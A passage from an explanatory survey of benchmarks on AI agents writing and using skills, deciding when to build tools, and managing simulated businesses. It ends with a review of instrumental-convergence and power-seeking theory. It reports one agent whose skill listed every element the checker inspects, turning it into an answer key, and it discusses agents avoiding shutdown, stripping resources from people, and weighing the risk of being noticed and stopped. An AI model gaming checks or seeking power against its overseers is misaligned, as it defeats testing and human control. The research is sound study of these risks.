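| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

Human-written skills raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while the agents' own skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

The human-written skills often supplied a fact or method that the agents lacked. In one task, agents had to use river flow records to identify monitoring stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised their own statistical methods and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the exact functions to call, they succeeded in 68.5%.

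The benchmark favours human-written skills, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could do without them and chose skills of much higher quality than the average public one. Even so, these skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The most exhaustive skills raised success rates by only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and medium-length ones, but only five tasks had skills that exhaustive.

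#### Why the earlier figure was smaller

An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, found that self-written skills lowered success rates by only 1.3 points on average. In that version, the same agent wrote down useful procedures and then did the task, so it could still draw on whatever it had worked out while writing.

In the later version, one session writes the skill and another does the task. The first gets Anthropic's skill for writing skills and instructions not to solve the task. The second starts fresh with the same task and the finished skill. This is closer to how a stored skill would work in practice, because a later session has only what the earlier one wrote down. The models and some of the tasks also changed between the two versions, so the larger drop isn't necessarily due to the separate sessions.

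#### What went wrong

Li and colleagues read some of the runs with the most extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. An agent that ignores its skill should do about as well as one without a skill, so ignored skills explain the lack of a gain better than they explain the drop.

Writing the skill sometimes interfered with the task. Claude Code had to write a skill and then do the task in the same trial. When the task was to convert a 3D scene to another file format, it produced a correct file while writing the skill. It left the file in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task yet, and the trial ended before it finished the skill.

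Other skills contained mistakes that the agent relied on in the next session. For a task on measuring vital signs with radar, an agent wrote a script whose limits were too loose to catch an implausible result. The human-written skill cross-checked results with a second method.

The clearest success for a self-written skill came on a task about an app's unstable display. Claude Code solved it every time with its own skill and never with the human-written one. But the agent had written its skill inside the task's workspace, and the skill listed the app's faulty components and every element the checker would inspect, so it was closer to an answer key than a reusable method.

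### Writing a skill to use it once

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested skills for investment work such as choosing a portfolio, estimating losses in a crisis and extracting figures from company accounts. In one condition, the agent had to write one to three skills, load them and then do the task, all within 12 turns. The scores below give partial credit, with 1 for a perfect answer, and leave out one small model that scored zero on every task.

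| Condition | Average score | Tokens per task | Turns per task | Tokens per full point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0.366 | 38,800 | 7.5 | 106,000 |
| Human-written skill | 0.528 | 35,400 | 7.3 | 67,000 |
| Agent-written skill | 0.371 | 63,600 | 9.3 | 171,000 |

When the agents wrote their own skills, they used about 25,000 extra tokens per task and gained almost nothing in accuracy. They loaded those skills in nearly 98% of runs, so lack of use doesn't explain the small gain. Each skill served only one task, so the tokens used to write it couldn't benefit later ones. Bek and colleagues point out that such skills might still help if agents kept, tested and corrected them over many tasks.

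The benefit of the human-written skills came largely from the software that came with them. The skills included tested programs for finding the best portfolio, while agents without skills had neither these programs nor the other specialised financial tools. With the skills, scores on the simplest portfolio task rose from 0.247 to 0.719. Scores didn't rise at all on extracting standard figures from accounts, which agents could already do with a general search tool. The experiment can't separate the value of the instructions from the value of the programs.

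### Learning from an attempt

In both benchmarks, the agents wrote their skills before doing the task. MUSE-Autoskill and the system from Ni and colleagues had better results, and both worked from completed runs. An agent can see from a completed run which files exist, which commands fail and what a correct result looks like.

Researchers mainly tested both systems on the tasks that had produced the skills. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether such skills help with related tasks. Its 180 tasks are divided into 30 families, and the tasks in each family share a common procedure. An agent first attempts three tasks from a family. After an attempt, a model can write or revise a skill using a summary of the run and feedback from the checker. The skills then stay fixed while the agent attempts three harder tasks. One hides the same need inside a broader request, another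 offers a shortcut that would pass a superficial check, and the third requires several skills at once.

In one version of the test, agents started with an incomplete human-written skill and revised it after failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 37.8% of the learning tasks without a skill and 51.1% when it repeated them with the revised skills. On the harder tasks, it scored 38.9% both with and without the revised skills. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% on the harder tasks with its revised skills and 35.6% without them.

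Agents often did better with records of their earlier runs than with the skills drawn from those records. Lei and colleagues infer that writing a skill discards details that matter later. Revising skills more often didn't reliably fix this, because revisions could also add clutter and details that applied only to one task. An agent with few past runs may therefore do better to keep the records and wait to write a general skill until it has several similar cases to compare. But long records take more tokens to read, so a skill becomes more worthwhile as records accumulate.

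### Testing a skill before keeping it

An average success rate can hide the harm that a skill does. *The Regression Tax* (2026) examined nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks and separated the tasks that agents solved only with a skill from those they solved only without one. The best skills beat the rest mainly because they caused fewer failures.

Suppose a skill lets an agent solve 15 tasks in 100 that it used to fail, but makes it fail ten that it used to solve. Preventing half of those new failures would double the net gain, from five tasks to ten, even if the skill helped on no additional tasks.

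Some of these failures occurred because an agent followed a skill's procedure without looking closely at the actual files, or skipped checks it would otherwise have made. Having a skill in the prompt could also change what an agent did, even if the agent never opened the skill.

*SkillGen* describes a system that looks for such harm while it writes a skill. It compares successful runs with failed ones to find what the agent should do differently. An agent that learned only from its successful runs might record steps that it also took in failed ones. The system then writes several candidate skills and compares results on the same tasks with and without each one.

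Testing a skill thoroughly can take far more tokens than writing it. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% takes roughly 350 independent runs with the skill and 350 without it. Repeating the same tasks under both conditions can reduce that number, but few agents could justify even 100 test runs for a skill they expect to use 20 times. Ni and colleagues' check, which reruns the stored programs in a clean workspace, takes far fewer runs. It can catch a broken script, but it can't show that the agent would have done better without the skill.

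Testing a skill with one model may also reveal little about whether it will help another. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) cites a study in which, on 87% of tasks, at least one model gained nothing from a given skill.

The layout of a skill can affect how often agents succeed. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJuror*, rewrote the skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks in two forms with the same content. One put everything in a single file, while the other had a short main file that pointed to supporting documents. Agents passed 17 more of 410 runs with the second form, a gain of about four percentage points. The second form worked best when the supporting documents helped with writing, checking or repairing the result, and less well when success depended on an exact output format or numerical threshold.

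### Who pays for the skill

Some agents build their skills while they work, which uses some of the tokens spent on each task. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) compares three such methods with a plain agent on 655 tasks in WebArena, a set of realistic websites. One method stores workflows in ordinary language, another stores Python functions, and the third stores lessons from successes and failures. Agents using these methods could take up to 10 steps per task. The plain agent could take up to 15, a limit that usually kept its total token use no higher than theirs.

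| Model | Plain agent: success | Plain agent: tokens per task | Stored functions: success | Stored functions: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% | 73,600 | 41.0% | 107,300 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% | 90,200 | 29.0% | 99,800 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% | 95,500 | 40.2% | 125,800 |

Storing functions was the most successful of the three methods with every model, but the plain agent did better and used fewer tokens. On a set of business software tasks, the plain agent tied with the method that stores lessons. Part of the plain agent's advantage may be unrelated to skills, because its software also removed duplicated text from each page.

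Hajimiri and colleagues note that building the skills before work starts can make more sense for a stable website the agent visits often.

The SkillsBench success rates leave out the time people spent writing the skills. Suppose an expert needs four hours at $100 an hour to write a skill, and it raises an agent's success rate by 20 percentage points on a task worth $20. Each use is then worth an extra $4, apart from any change in token costs, so the skill pays for itself after 100 uses. Writing it is reasonable for a daily task, but not for one that comes up once a year.

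Agents can write skills much more cheaply. Ni and colleagues' system turned a completed run into programs for about a dollar per task. On a task worth $20, a skill that raises the success rate by five percentage points would repay that dollar in one use. But a skill that lowers the success rate, as the agents' own skills did on average in SkillsBench, isn't worth writing even at that price.

Model developers can also do part of the work by training models to use skills better. *SKT* (2026) describes a method that generated tasks from 2,000 public skills and kept 27,164 successful runs in which an agent actually used every required skill. Training on these runs made a range of models better at using skills, and the improvement was larger when the training covered more skills.

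## Whether AI agents choose well when to build

If an agent's skills don't help, it may be writing them badly or writing them for the wrong tasks. Most tests can't separate these faults, because they make the agent write a skill whether or not the task needs one. Wang and Xu designed AllocBench, a test from July 2026, to study how agents decide whether to write a skill.

### The same choice with balls and with scripts

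An agent in AllocBench receives 60 tasks of eight types, one at a time, and can build at most three tools. Each tool scores a point for the current task and for every later task of the same type. Three of the types come up about 17 times each, and the other five about twice each. The agent knows there are eight types but has to find out from the tasks which are common. On these sequences, the best strategy on average is not to build a tool when a type first appears, but to build one if the type appears again.

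Each model faced the same 24 sequences in four versions.

- Balls: the agent draws coloured balls from a bag. If it keeps a red ball, it also collects every later red ball, and it can keep three colours.
- Claims: the tasks are numerical problems, such as finding who remains when every sixth person in a circle of 168 drops out until one is left. The agent claims a type or skips it, and never has to solve anything.
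- Code: to claim a type, the agent must also write a Python function that solves it. The claim scores whether or not the function works, but the agent doesn't know that.
- Scripts: the agent writes scripts, runs them on later problems and scores only for correct answers. It can also try to work out an answer by hand.

The table shows how often a model that used up one of its three tools did so on a type's first appearance.

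| Model | Balls | Claims | Code | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |

All four models usually waited for a repeat with balls and hardly ever did with scripts. Three of them changed as soon as they had to write code, even though nothing ran it. GPT-5.6 Sol still waited most of the time then, and stopped when its scripts had to work. It was also the only model whose score didn't drop from the ball version to the code version.

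The percentages leave out sequences in which a model built nothing. GPT-5.4-mini wrote no script in 13 of the 24 sequences and claimed nothing in 17, so its figures for those two versions rest on few decisions.

The models seem to have had little trouble recognising the types, since fewer than 5% of their attempts to run a script used one written for a different type. What they wrote as they worked suggests that they were thinking about different things in the two versions. On the second ball of one sequence, Opus wrote that it was "too early to commit a keep". On the first problem of the script version, it announced a script for that type of problem and didn't mention the limit of three. In another sequence, it didn't mention the limit until it had one script left.

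### What waiting is worth

Waiting loses the agent a point on the task it passes on, but building too soon may use one of its three tools on a rare type and lose about 15 points that a common type would have earned. Wang and Xu put a rare type among the first three tasks of every sequence, so an agent that builds for each new type always wastes at least one tool. On these sequences, waiting for a type's second appearance earns 43.0 points on average, compared with 34.6 for building at the first.

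But the agent doesn't know how the sequences were made. If it considers every mix of frequencies equally likely, building at a type's first appearance earns an expected 36.7 points, waiting for the second earns 37.0, and waiting for the third earns 35.5. Under that assumption, many types are moderately common, and choosing the fourth most common instead of the third loses few points.

A model that builds immediately is therefore not making an obvious mistake, given what it knows. The same model treats the same information differently when it has to write code, which is better evidence of a fault.

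The loss was also modest when tools were free. Haiku scored 37.5 points in the version with balls and 32.7 in the version with code, out of a possible 49.7. With five tools instead of three, it scored about the same in both (51.0 and 51.5), because five tools cover most of the eight types and an early mistake matters less.

A tighter limit didn't make Haiku more selective. With only one tool and code to write, it used the tool on the first type it saw.

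### Raising the price of a tool

Wang and Xu then deducted points for each tool Haiku built and stated the deduction in the prompt. When a tool takes 24 points, it almost never earns them back, since even a common type comes up only about 17 times. Someone who knew all the tasks in advance would build only one tool across the 24 sequences. The table gives the results with a limit of three tools. The percentages show how often Haiku committed when it saw a new type and had not yet reached the limit.

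| Price of a tool | Balls: committed at first sight | Balls: net points | Code: committed at first sight | Code: net points | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 37.5 | 97% | 32.7 | 49.7 |
| 10 | 5% | 10.1 | 100% | 2.9 | 19.7 |
| 24 | 6% | −33.4 | 99% | −38.5 | 0.1 |

A higher price made Haiku wait longer with balls but made no difference with code. This difference mattered most at a price of 10, where Haiku kept about half of the possible profit with balls and very little with code.

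At a price of 24, Haiku did badly in both versions. In the abstract version, with balls, it waited for a colour to repeat and then bought it, at least once in every sequence. It lost 33.4 points, when buying nothing would have left it on zero. So even there, Haiku was better at identifying the common types than at judging whether any of them was worth the price.

### Why the models might build too soon

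Wang and Xu suspect that the cause is how developers train models to write code. Training sets usually contain unrelated problems with separate rewards, so a tool written for one problem never helps with the next. Some training also penalises long answers. Training of this kind would not reward a model for saving tools for later. Outsiders can't check this conjecture because developers don't publish enough about their training.

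Training on the abstract choice didn't fix the problem in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Wang and Xu rewarded it for collecting as many balls as possible, and the share of its commitments made at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. It committed at first sight just as rarely with coins in a treasure chest or arrows in a quiver. But when numerical problems replaced the objects, it committed at first sight 69% of the time, compared with 62% before training. With scripts, it did so 95% of the time, compared with 91% before. Both differences could be due to chance.

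This was one training method applied to a fairly small model, which often failed to give a valid response when it had to write code. Training on a wider range of tasks might carry over better.

AllocBench is also artificial. Its types are sharply distinct and their frequencies never change, whereas real requests overlap and some become less common over time. The test used only 24 sequences, and the two GPT models ran with reasoning off because the interface didn't allow tools with reasoning on. Wang and Xu doubt that reasoning would close the gap, partly because the Claude models wrote out their thoughts and still built too soon.

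Another experiment suggests it could help a good deal. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a version of Weitzman's problem. One of three closed boxes holds a prize, and the model can either choose a box or check one first, which reduces the value of the prize. When the model knew the probability that each box held the prize, it followed the best policy 94% of the time with reasoning and 20% of the time without it.

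### Estimating what a task will take

To calculate a break-even number, an agent has to estimate how much of its budget it would use to do the task directly and how much it would use to build the tool. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models estimate the budget needed to finish work in progress. They recorded complete runs on a box-pushing puzzle, research questions, software repairs and a warehouse simulation. They then replayed each run up to a certain turn and asked the same model how much more of its budget it would need, or whether success was no longer possible.

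On all four kinds of work, every model underestimated the resources it still needed more often than it overestimated them. On runs that went on to fail, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Models that did the work better weren't reliably better at estimating its remaining cost. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most software repairs, 72%, but its estimated range contained the true cost only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant completed 58%, and its range contained the true cost 44% of the time.

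It isn't clear whether such optimism leads agents to build too much or too little. An agent that underestimates the work of doing the task directly will undervalue a tool, and one that underestimates the work of building the tool will overvalue it. If it underestimates both kinds of work, and the work of using the tool, by the same proportion, the break-even number doesn't change, but the agent may still run out of budget before it finishes the tool.

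### Deciding whether to use an existing tool

Models also often misjudge whether to use a tool that already exists. This decision should be easier than whether to build one, since the agent doesn't have to justify the work of building a tool or predict how often it will be needed.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same questions without a tool, with a tool every time, and with the choice left to the model. One set of 500 questions asked for descriptions of people, places and other things that users had mentioned to chatbots. The tool for this set was web search. The table gives factual accuracy scores out of 1, with the share of questions on which the model searched in brackets.

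| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's own choice | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but on the wrong questions, and gained nothing overall. Searching also lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on about a third of the questions for which it already had a good answer.

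The hindsight optimum somewhat overstates what an agent with perfect judgement could achieve, because it takes the better of two answers after both are scored. Some of the difference between the two answers is luck, which no agent could predict.

Smaller models often use tools when they don't need to. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on questions at three difficulty levels. On 750 easy questions, such as simple sums or the capital of France, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls.

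When told that tools were expensive, the models made fewer calls, but they also skipped calls they needed. On average across the six models, each call skipped on a hard question reduced accuracy nearly three times as much as one skipped on an easy question. Telling an agent to build fewer tools could similarly discourage it from building useful ones.

### Simulated factories and shops

Long simulations give agents more time to benefit from an investment. In the computer game Factorio, players mine raw materials and build machines to process them. Research uses up materials at first but unlocks better machines. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) told six models to build the largest factory they could.

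Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently invested in research. About 3,000 steps into a 5,000-step game, it began using the electric mining drills it had unlocked, and its production score rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Other models often pursued short-term goals. For example, Gemini 2 spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. Claude was also the best of the six at building factories to order, so research explains only part of its lead. All six models are now long out of date.

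Newer simulations put agents in charge of businesses, where the main investment is stock. The Vending-Bench tests give an agent one vending machine, while *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives it 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan to manage for 180 simulated days. In *AutoVend*, the agent pays for stock when it orders, waits about three days for delivery, and pays 35 yuan for each day's visit to a machine. Unsold stock takes up warehouse space, which costs rent, and eventually expires.

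Shi and colleagues compared five models with a simple program that sets stock levels from the past 30 days' sales and refills the machines every week.

| Manager | Final net assets (yuan) | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 89% |
| Simple program | 211,000 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 32% |
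| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 42% |

Every model made money in all three of its runs, but only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the program.

The other models made mistakes in both directions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost no stock, but on an average day a quarter of its machines were empty, even though it had suitable products in the warehouse. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in five weeks, although some of the products weren't selling at all. The warehouse already held 2,158 units of one of those unsold products when Kimi ordered 80 more. DeepSeek once paid for a visit to add four items to a machine it had filled the day before and that had earned about 5 yuan since.

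The models didn't clearly improve with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly towards the end than near the start, though conditions had also changed by then. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than it had, corrected the mistake, then repeated it five days later.

Spending more on the model was a good investment here. Each GPT-6.1 Sol run cost only about $240, roughly $237 more than a DeepSeek run, and earned about 175,000 yuan more. DeepSeek earned far more per dollar of model cost, since Sol cost about 80 times as much to run and produced 2.9 times the growth in assets. But total earnings should matter more to the owner of such a business, so Sol is the better choice.

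These simulations measure overall results, so a poor result may come from bad pricing or a weak choice of products instead of bad investment. Model rankings also depend on the business being simulated. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents acted as the farmers, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

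### Remedies

Because models chose better when they only had to claim a type, Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide when to build and another write the tool, though they haven't tested this. The simple program's success in AutoVend suggests that ordinary software could make some of these decisions, for example by applying the break-even rule to each kind of request.

Researchers have tested remedies for some related problems, such as stopping a run as soon as the model judges that it can't succeed. Lin and colleagues calculated that this would save 28% to 64% of the tokens that the five models used on failed runs, and would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The same rule could limit what an agent loses on a tool it can't get to work.

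Training also improved these judgements. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters correctly judged whether it could still finish a puzzle 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% of the time afterwards. Its estimates of the resources it still needed improved less, and the true figure fell within the range it gave 47% of the time. Models trained to make estimates for one kind of task scored only 17% to 36% as high on another.

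Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations as it reads a question to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Based on the prediction, their system starts the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it can solve the problem directly or that it needs a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues used a similar predictor to ration searches. When Gemma 3 27B could search on only 40% of the questions, it scored 0.67 by searching on the first questions where it chose to search, and 0.71 by searching on those where the predictor estimated it most needed help.

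Wu and colleagues were much less successful at predicting whether a search would improve the answer. A model's need for help depends on the model and the question, but a tool's usefulness also depends on what the tool returns. The value of a tool that doesn't exist yet is probably even harder to predict, because it also depends on how well the agent builds the tool and how many suitable tasks follow.

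Ding and colleagues improved their model's decisions by giving it estimates of the relevant probabilities. With these estimates, it followed the best policy in 94% of games in the box problem, up from 23%. A large gain is unsurprising, since nobody can reliably find the best policy without knowing the probabilities.

The gains were smaller when the probabilities were uncertain. In one task, the model had to read a data file in an unknown format, and could either test the format first or just run its code. After ordinary training, it always tested first, regardless of the relative penalties for testing and running code. With estimates of the likely format, it changed its approach as the penalties changed, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

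A model can also learn by comparing both options from the same starting point. *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could use either a single tool or a stored skill that runs several tools in sequence. The skill was better at 37% of the decision points examined and the single tool at 21%, with little difference at the rest. Ordinary training didn't teach models to tell these cases apart.

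In one training method, the model completes a task, then goes back to the first point where it could have chosen differently and tries the other option. Part of its reward depends on which choice led to the better result. Two small models trained this way completed more tasks, and their more frequent use of skills did not fully explain the improvement. Teaching an agent when to build a tool this way would require each trial to continue over many later tasks, because most of the savings that justify a tool come after the task that prompted it.

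## Whether AI agents would gather resources for almost any goal

An agent converting a large batch of files has a reason to want more computing power. Some researchers go further and argue that a capable enough agent would want computing power, money and materials for almost any goal its developers gave it.

An agent pursues an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve something else, and a *final goal* for its own sake. An agent told to make paperclips has a reason to stay switched on, even though that isn't a final goal, because it will expect fewer paperclips if someone destroys it. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons like this to preserve themselves, keep their existing goals and amass resources. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very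 different final goals would find the same instrumental goals useful, so many would probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the Earth into computers to search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers.

The thesis seems to conflict with calculations for fixed goals, where small tasks justify no investment in capability and the best investment for a large task may grow only with the square root of its size. Mathematical versions of the thesis make it easier to see which assumptions lead to the different answer.

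### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent in a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent adds up how much it values the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total. A resource can be energy, matter, or a technology, such as a spacecraft that lets the agent act in distant regions.

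The important case is a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent, which might include the region where people live. The agent would act there only to collect resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a *cheap lunch* if it preserves the resources it relies on and produces new ones. They have in mind investments such as solar panels, which take energy to make but later collect more than they took.

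Suppose a cheap lunch uses only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle. Adding the lunch to that plan does no harm, so at least one best plan takes resources from the region. If the new resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes some. This holds even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

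The paper's worked example is the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of four cells each, and the agent cares only about the first, where every cell is 0. Using the first region alone, the agent can burn two cells and turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four cells of the second region instead, it can turn all four cells of the first into 1s.

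An agent that gives some weight to 1s in the second region will still burn or change all but at most one of the region's 0s. People who live there and want the region left alone won't get their wish, whether or not the agent cares about the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent strips a neglected region almost bare if its goal is large enough to use everything there, meaning that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the neglected region has cells. If the first region had only a single 0, the agent would need only one of the four cells in the second, neglected region. Burning the other three would make no difference to its goal, so the model doesn't determine whether the agent burns them. Even a slight disadvantage to burning them would be a reason to leave them.

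The definition of a cheap lunch also excludes most of the drawbacks that make investment a difficult choice. At every step, the agent must get back the resources it used, so a solar panel strictly qualifies only if one step is long enough for the panel to generate as much energy as went into it. A cheap lunch also can't divert resources from a better use. Delay doesn't matter, because only the final state counts.

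The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent could use both the asteroid belt and the Earth. Anyone claiming that it would spare the Earth would have to show that stripping the planet uses more resources than it yields. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. But that figure measures only the energy available, and their model does not specify how many resources it would take to collect that energy against people's resistance.

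### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. Their agent moves between states, receives a reward in each and discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the discounted total reward from the best plan that starts at s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

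Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state, for example because it has been shut down, has a power of 1/2. If it can settle in the better of two states, its power is 2/3. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11, and an eleventh state would add less than 0.01.

Turner and colleagues work out what most agents would do by taking a reward function and swapping its rewards between states in every possible way. Suppose action A gives the agent a relabelled copy of every option that action B gives, plus some extra ones. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many of the swapped versions favour A as favour B, whatever the discount rate.

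The results cover more environments if the agent doesn't discount future rewards, because only its final state then matters. Such an agent tends to head for the larger set of possible final states. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays in the "game over" state for good, while a live player can reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's own scoring. By the same reasoning, most would favour avoiding shutdown.

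Discounting makes extra options worth less if they take time to reach. Suppose rewards are again random, and an agent can either settle at once in one of two states or travel ten more steps without reward and then choose among ten other states.

| Discount factor γ | Share of reward functions for which the agent should travel |
|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 83% |
| 0.99 | 68% |
| 0.95 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 10% |

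Without discounting, the best of the 12 states is one of the ten distant ones five times in six. Discounting by 5% per step is enough to keep most agents nearby.

Gaining power can also be a detour. In another example from the paper, one route leads to a position from which the agent can reach any of three final states, while a second route leads more directly to two of them. That position gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, the best final state is one of the two that the agent can reach by the second route.

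These results concern options, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent always finds the best plan and can see the whole state of its environment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many kinds of agent that plan less well. Such agents seek power under a larger share of possible settings when there is more power to gain.

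### Predicting choices without knowing the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks which kinds of power we should expect an agent to choose if we know nothing about its goals. Each position lets the agent bring about certain *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, but its utilities are random, and no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it prefers.

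| What the stronger position offers | Chance that the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery of the weaker position, and more | Over 50% |
| An improvement on the weaker position in every direction | 100% |
| As many lotteries as the weaker position after relabelling outcomes, and more | At least 50% |
| An improvement in every direction after relabelling outcomes | Over 50% |

An improvement in every direction lets an agent shift some probability from any outcome to any other, whatever it could achieve before. More money or computing power might come close to this if it helps with every possible aim, and an agent would then accept a small enough risk to get it. But most real choices close off some options while opening others, so Tarsney expects that one option will rarely, if ever, improve on another in every direction.

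Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict every choice. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other nine will prefer the first position, because it is sure of a good result there and has only a 92% chance of one in the second. An agent that cares about getting a single outcome will prefer the second, which raises its chance from 11% to 25%. Predicting which position an agent will prefer therefore requires knowing something about what it wants.

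*Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem, because no agent could be in a better position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. If future agents have a good chance of getting it, the thesis predicts their behaviour fairly well even if we don't know their goals. The thesis predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful can't hope for total control, and where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life.

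### What it costs to gain power

Resources are rarely free, partly because other people may object when an agent gathers them. Suppose an agent completes its task with probability a by the direct route and b with extra resources. There is also a chance p that people notice the attempt to get the resources and stop the agent, in which case the task fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × b is greater than a, or

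p < 1 − a/b

| Success by the direct route | Success with extra resources | Highest acceptable risk of being stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 95% | 99% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09% |

An agent that already succeeds 95% of the time has no reason to accept a risk of more than 5%, even for absolute power, where b is 1. Extra resources would be useful to all three agents in the table, but only the first has much reason to take risks to get them. This is not very reassuring if people are unlikely to notice what the agent is doing or are too weak to stop it.

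An agent can also get resources by trading. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it trades and cooperates as long as this brings in more resources than taking them by force. Waser had argued that cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal, and that intelligent systems would therefore behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be an agent's easiest way to get resources from people, but only while the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

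One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates claims that arguments about dangerous AI often run together:

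- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom moves straight from the first claim to the second when he states the thesis, and the argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. And most people who want higher pay don't want to rule the world.

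Thorstad objects that swapping rewards between states provides little evidence of how an actual agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of swapping the values would make him a criminal, but the added options wouldn't make him any more dangerous as he is.

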